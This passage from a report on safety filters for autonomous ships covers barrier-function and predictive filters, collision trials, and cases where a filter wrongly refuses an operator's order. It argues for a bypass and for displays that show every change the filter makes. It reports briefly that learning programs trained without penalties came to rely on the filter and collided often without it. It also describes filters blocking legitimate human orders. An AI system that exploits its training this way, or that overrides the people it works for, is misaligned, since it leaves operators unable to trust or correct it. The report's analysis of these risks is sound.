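The filter accepts an order only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

This means that *h* may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α determines how late the filter starts to act. If *c* is the speed at which the vessels are closing, the condition becomes

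*c* ≤ α(*d*² − *r*²) / (2*d*)

In most of the tests, the radius was 15 metres and α was 1 per second. With these values, the vessels may approach each other at up to 4.4 metres per second when they are 20 metres apart, at up to about 1 metre per second at 16 metres, and not at all at 15 metres.

The filter cannot predict what the other vessel will do, so it is based on the worst case. If the other vessel could approach at 2 metres per second, the filter would make its own vessel move away once the two were less than about 17 metres apart. With several vessels nearby, the order has to satisfy a separate condition of this kind for each one.

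These settings suit small boats that respond almost at once. Suppose a container ship is heading at 12 knots for a fixed platform with a safety radius of 500 metres. With α at 1 per second, the filter would not act until the ship was about 506 metres from the platform, although a ship of that kind may need two kilometres to stop. With α at 0.01 per second, the filter would start to act at about 1,400 metres. Designers therefore have to tune the filter to the ship.

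The second method, a predictive safety filter, uses a model of how the ship moves. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, describe one that works as follows:

1. It starts from the ship's present position, heading and speed.
2. It looks for a series of 50 orders, half a second apart, that the engine and rudder can carry out.
3. Every predicted position has to be a safe distance from obstacles, and the ship has to end in a state from which it can remain safe.
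4. Among the series that meet these conditions, it picks the one whose first order is closest to the proposed order.
5. The ship carries out that first order, and the calculation starts again.

The filter predicts 25 seconds ahead, which was enough for the simulated vessel, a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. That would be far too short for a 300-metre ship that may need more than 90 seconds to turn its first 10 degrees.

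The designer also chooses what counts as "closest". Vaaler and colleagues penalized a change in thrust 100 times as heavily as a comparable change in turning force, so their filter usually turns the ship instead of slowing it. An operator in a narrow channel might well prefer to slow down instead of turning.

The filter took less than 10 milliseconds on average to find an answer, so calculation speed is not a serious obstacle. For ships with less computing power, *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a shortcut. It first limits the command to what the engine and rudder can do, then corrects it for each safety condition in turn, and repeats this a few times.

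### What happened when researchers tested filters on vessels

Paine and colleagues simulated boats crossing a 64-metre circle from opposite sides at the same time, at 1 to 2 metres per second. They compared ordinary COLREG-based collision-avoidance software, the filter, and the two together. They defined a near miss as two boats coming within 10 metres of each other, and a collision as within 3 metres.

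| Method | Near misses in 100,000 encounters | Collisions | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLREG software only | 929 | 34 | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 5.4% |

The filter prevented collisions, but on its own it made the boats take long detours. It worked best as a backup to software that already followed the rules. Three uncrewed boats then ran on a river for about an hour with a fourth boat, whose human driver deliberately ignored COLREG at times. The uncrewed boats avoided it and each other.

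These good results depend on each boat having the others' positions. A filter cannot avoid a boat that the sensors have missed. Sometimes no safe order was left, for example because wind and current had pushed two boats too close together. The filter then relaxed its limit just enough to find the best available order, so even a "hard" limit may not hold in practice.

Vaaler and colleagues filtered the orders of a learning program that steered the simulated model ship. The ship collided three times in 300 runs based on real Norwegian waters and recorded traffic. In one collision, the filter had predicted that the other ship would go straight, but it turned towards the simulated ship. The test was harder than real traffic in one respect, because the recorded ships could not react to the simulated one. When crossing the Trondheim fjord, the ship never collided while the filter was in use, whereas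 a program trained and tested without a filter collided in 17 percent of runs.

The filter also had two weaknesses that would matter to a human operator. It intervened only at the last moment before a collision became unavoidable, when the ship was very close to the obstacle. Among hundreds of small islands, its safety margins sometimes kept the ship from reaching its destination even though a usable route existed.

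Another result bears on whether people might come to rely on a filter. Some learning programs trained with the filter on and received no penalty for dangerous orders. With the filter off, they completed only 23 percent of test runs without a collision, compared with 94 percent for programs that had been penalized each time the filter corrected them. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) also changes the program's reward when the filter intervenes. People learn differently, but an operator who never finds out about corrections has little reason to become more careful, so a filter should report every order it changes.

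None of these studies put a person's orders through the filter. In the river trial, the human driver's boat was the only one without it. Paine and colleagues report that human supervisors in related trials felt less stress when the filter was on, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

The closest evidence comes from road vehicles. In the shared-control systems described in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022), a controller on the vehicle carries out a remote driver's commands if they pass its safety check and overrides them if they don't. Researchers tested one such system with human operators and a real vehicle. *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving* (2022) notes that a controller that can change only the steering fails when only braking would prevent a collision. On a large ship, a controller that could only slow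 the ship would fail more often, because it would usually act too late.

### A false target, a half-finished turn and a deliberate grounding

The three degrees of force have very different effects depending on who is right.

| Situation | Warn | Ask for confirmation | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| False radar target, and the operator wants to continue | The ship continues | The ship continues after a few seconds | The ship avoids nothing and may run aground |
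| Correct turn half done, and the operator wants to reverse it | Helps if the operator reads the warning | Gives the operator time to see the mistake | Helps only if the software can recognise the danger early |
| Sinking ship, and the master wants to ground it | The ship grounds as ordered | The ship grounds after a few seconds | The ship may sink in deep water |

In the first case, the radar shows an echo in the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, but the operator can see on the camera that nothing is there. If the filter keeps the ship 150 metres from every target, the ship cannot pass, and the filter will stop it or push it towards the bank. The filter uses the same radar as the navigation software, so it repeats the mistake that made the operator take over.

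It would help to let the operator dismiss that one echo while the filter keeps protecting the ship from everything else. But operators can be wrong too, and the "false" target might be a kayak hard to see against the sun. The display could show the camera image of the spot before the operator confirms the dismissal. If a second sensor later detects something there, the filter should restore the target and warn the operator.

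A filter like the ones above would probably allow the operator's order in the half-finished turn, even though the order could cause a collision and so seems the best case for refusal. When the operator turns to port, the other ship is still several miles away, and in the next 25 seconds the container ship will travel about 150 metres, all through empty water. The filter would step in only shortly before a collision, when avoiding it might require a violent manoeuvre.

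To refuse the order earlier, the software would have to predict 20 minutes of the encounter, including what the other crew will do. COLREG is hard to automate for the same reason. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) suggests basing the safe set on rigid requirements, such as avoiding imminent collisions. This keeps false refusals down, but another safeguard would have to catch early mistakes like this one.

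A request for confirmation suits this case better. The operator should get control at once, with the rudder held where it is. If the operator's first order would reverse an avoiding turn, the display could explain that the ship is turning to avoid the crossing vessel and that the new course would pass within 100 metres of it, then ask for confirmation. The ship would keep turning to starboard while the operator read this. Even if the software was wrong, the operator would lose only a few seconds out of many minutes. If only seconds remained, asking for confirmation would be a mistake, and the display should only give a warning.

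In the third case, the ship is flooding and the master decides to run it onto a sandbank before it sinks. Deliberate beaching is rare but well established. In January 2007, British authorities had the badly damaged container ship *MSC Napoli* beached off Devon because they feared it would break up or sink. The York-Antwerp Rules, which shipowners and cargo owners widely use to share losses, include a provision for ships intentionally run aground for the common safety.

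A filter that treats all shallow water as unsafe would block an order to run the ship aground, even when grounding could save it. The Code calls for a stability system that reports which compartments have flooded and helps people assess whether the ship will survive, so a designer could add an exception for flooding. That exception could fail if the flooding damaged the sensors, and it would not cover grounding because of a fire. Designers cannot practically list every good reason for running aground.

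Confirmation works well here because the order is rare, hard to reverse and seldom needed within three seconds. The company could also require the master to give the order personally, or a second person to agree to it, as long as one person can still act if nobody else answers. The Code also leaves such decisions to people in its rules for the stability system, which should "suggest" a remedy when the ship is outside its stability limits or rolling too heavily.

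### Should there be a way around the filter?

Refusing a human command works best when the ship can directly check the reason for refusing, such as a padlocked switch or an order from a station that has no authority, and is much harder to justify when the reason is a prediction about traffic. If a company wants to filter steering and speed commands, the operator should be able to bypass the filter.

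The bypass should require one deliberate action and work even if the filter's computer has frozen. On a ship with people on board, the simplest design is to leave the filter out of the bridge's emergency steering. The filter could still correct orders from the shore, which pass through software anyway. The bypass should stay on until a person switches it off, and the ship should alert the master and log the reason.

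Some confused operators will use the bypass to carry out the same bad order, but they first have to notice that the software has rejected it, which may make them look again. Operators may also leave the bypass on for the whole watch, which a company could discover from its logs. If operators are usually right to bypass the filter, the company should correct the filter before it disciplines anyone.

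The opposite problem may be more dangerous, because an operator who does not know that the filter has changed an order will not think of bypassing it, just as the crew of *Manawanui* left the autopilot on. The display should therefore show the operator's order next to the one the ship is carrying out and give the reason for any difference, for instance "You ordered port 15. Ship holding starboard 10. Vessel on port bow, 300 metres."

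Before approving a filter that blocks mistaken orders, an authority could add trials of it to the takeover test. Half of these trials might involve a mistaken order, and half a correct order that conflicts with a faulty sensor. A filter that stops nine of ten mistaken orders might not merit approval if operators need a minute to override it when the radar is wrong.
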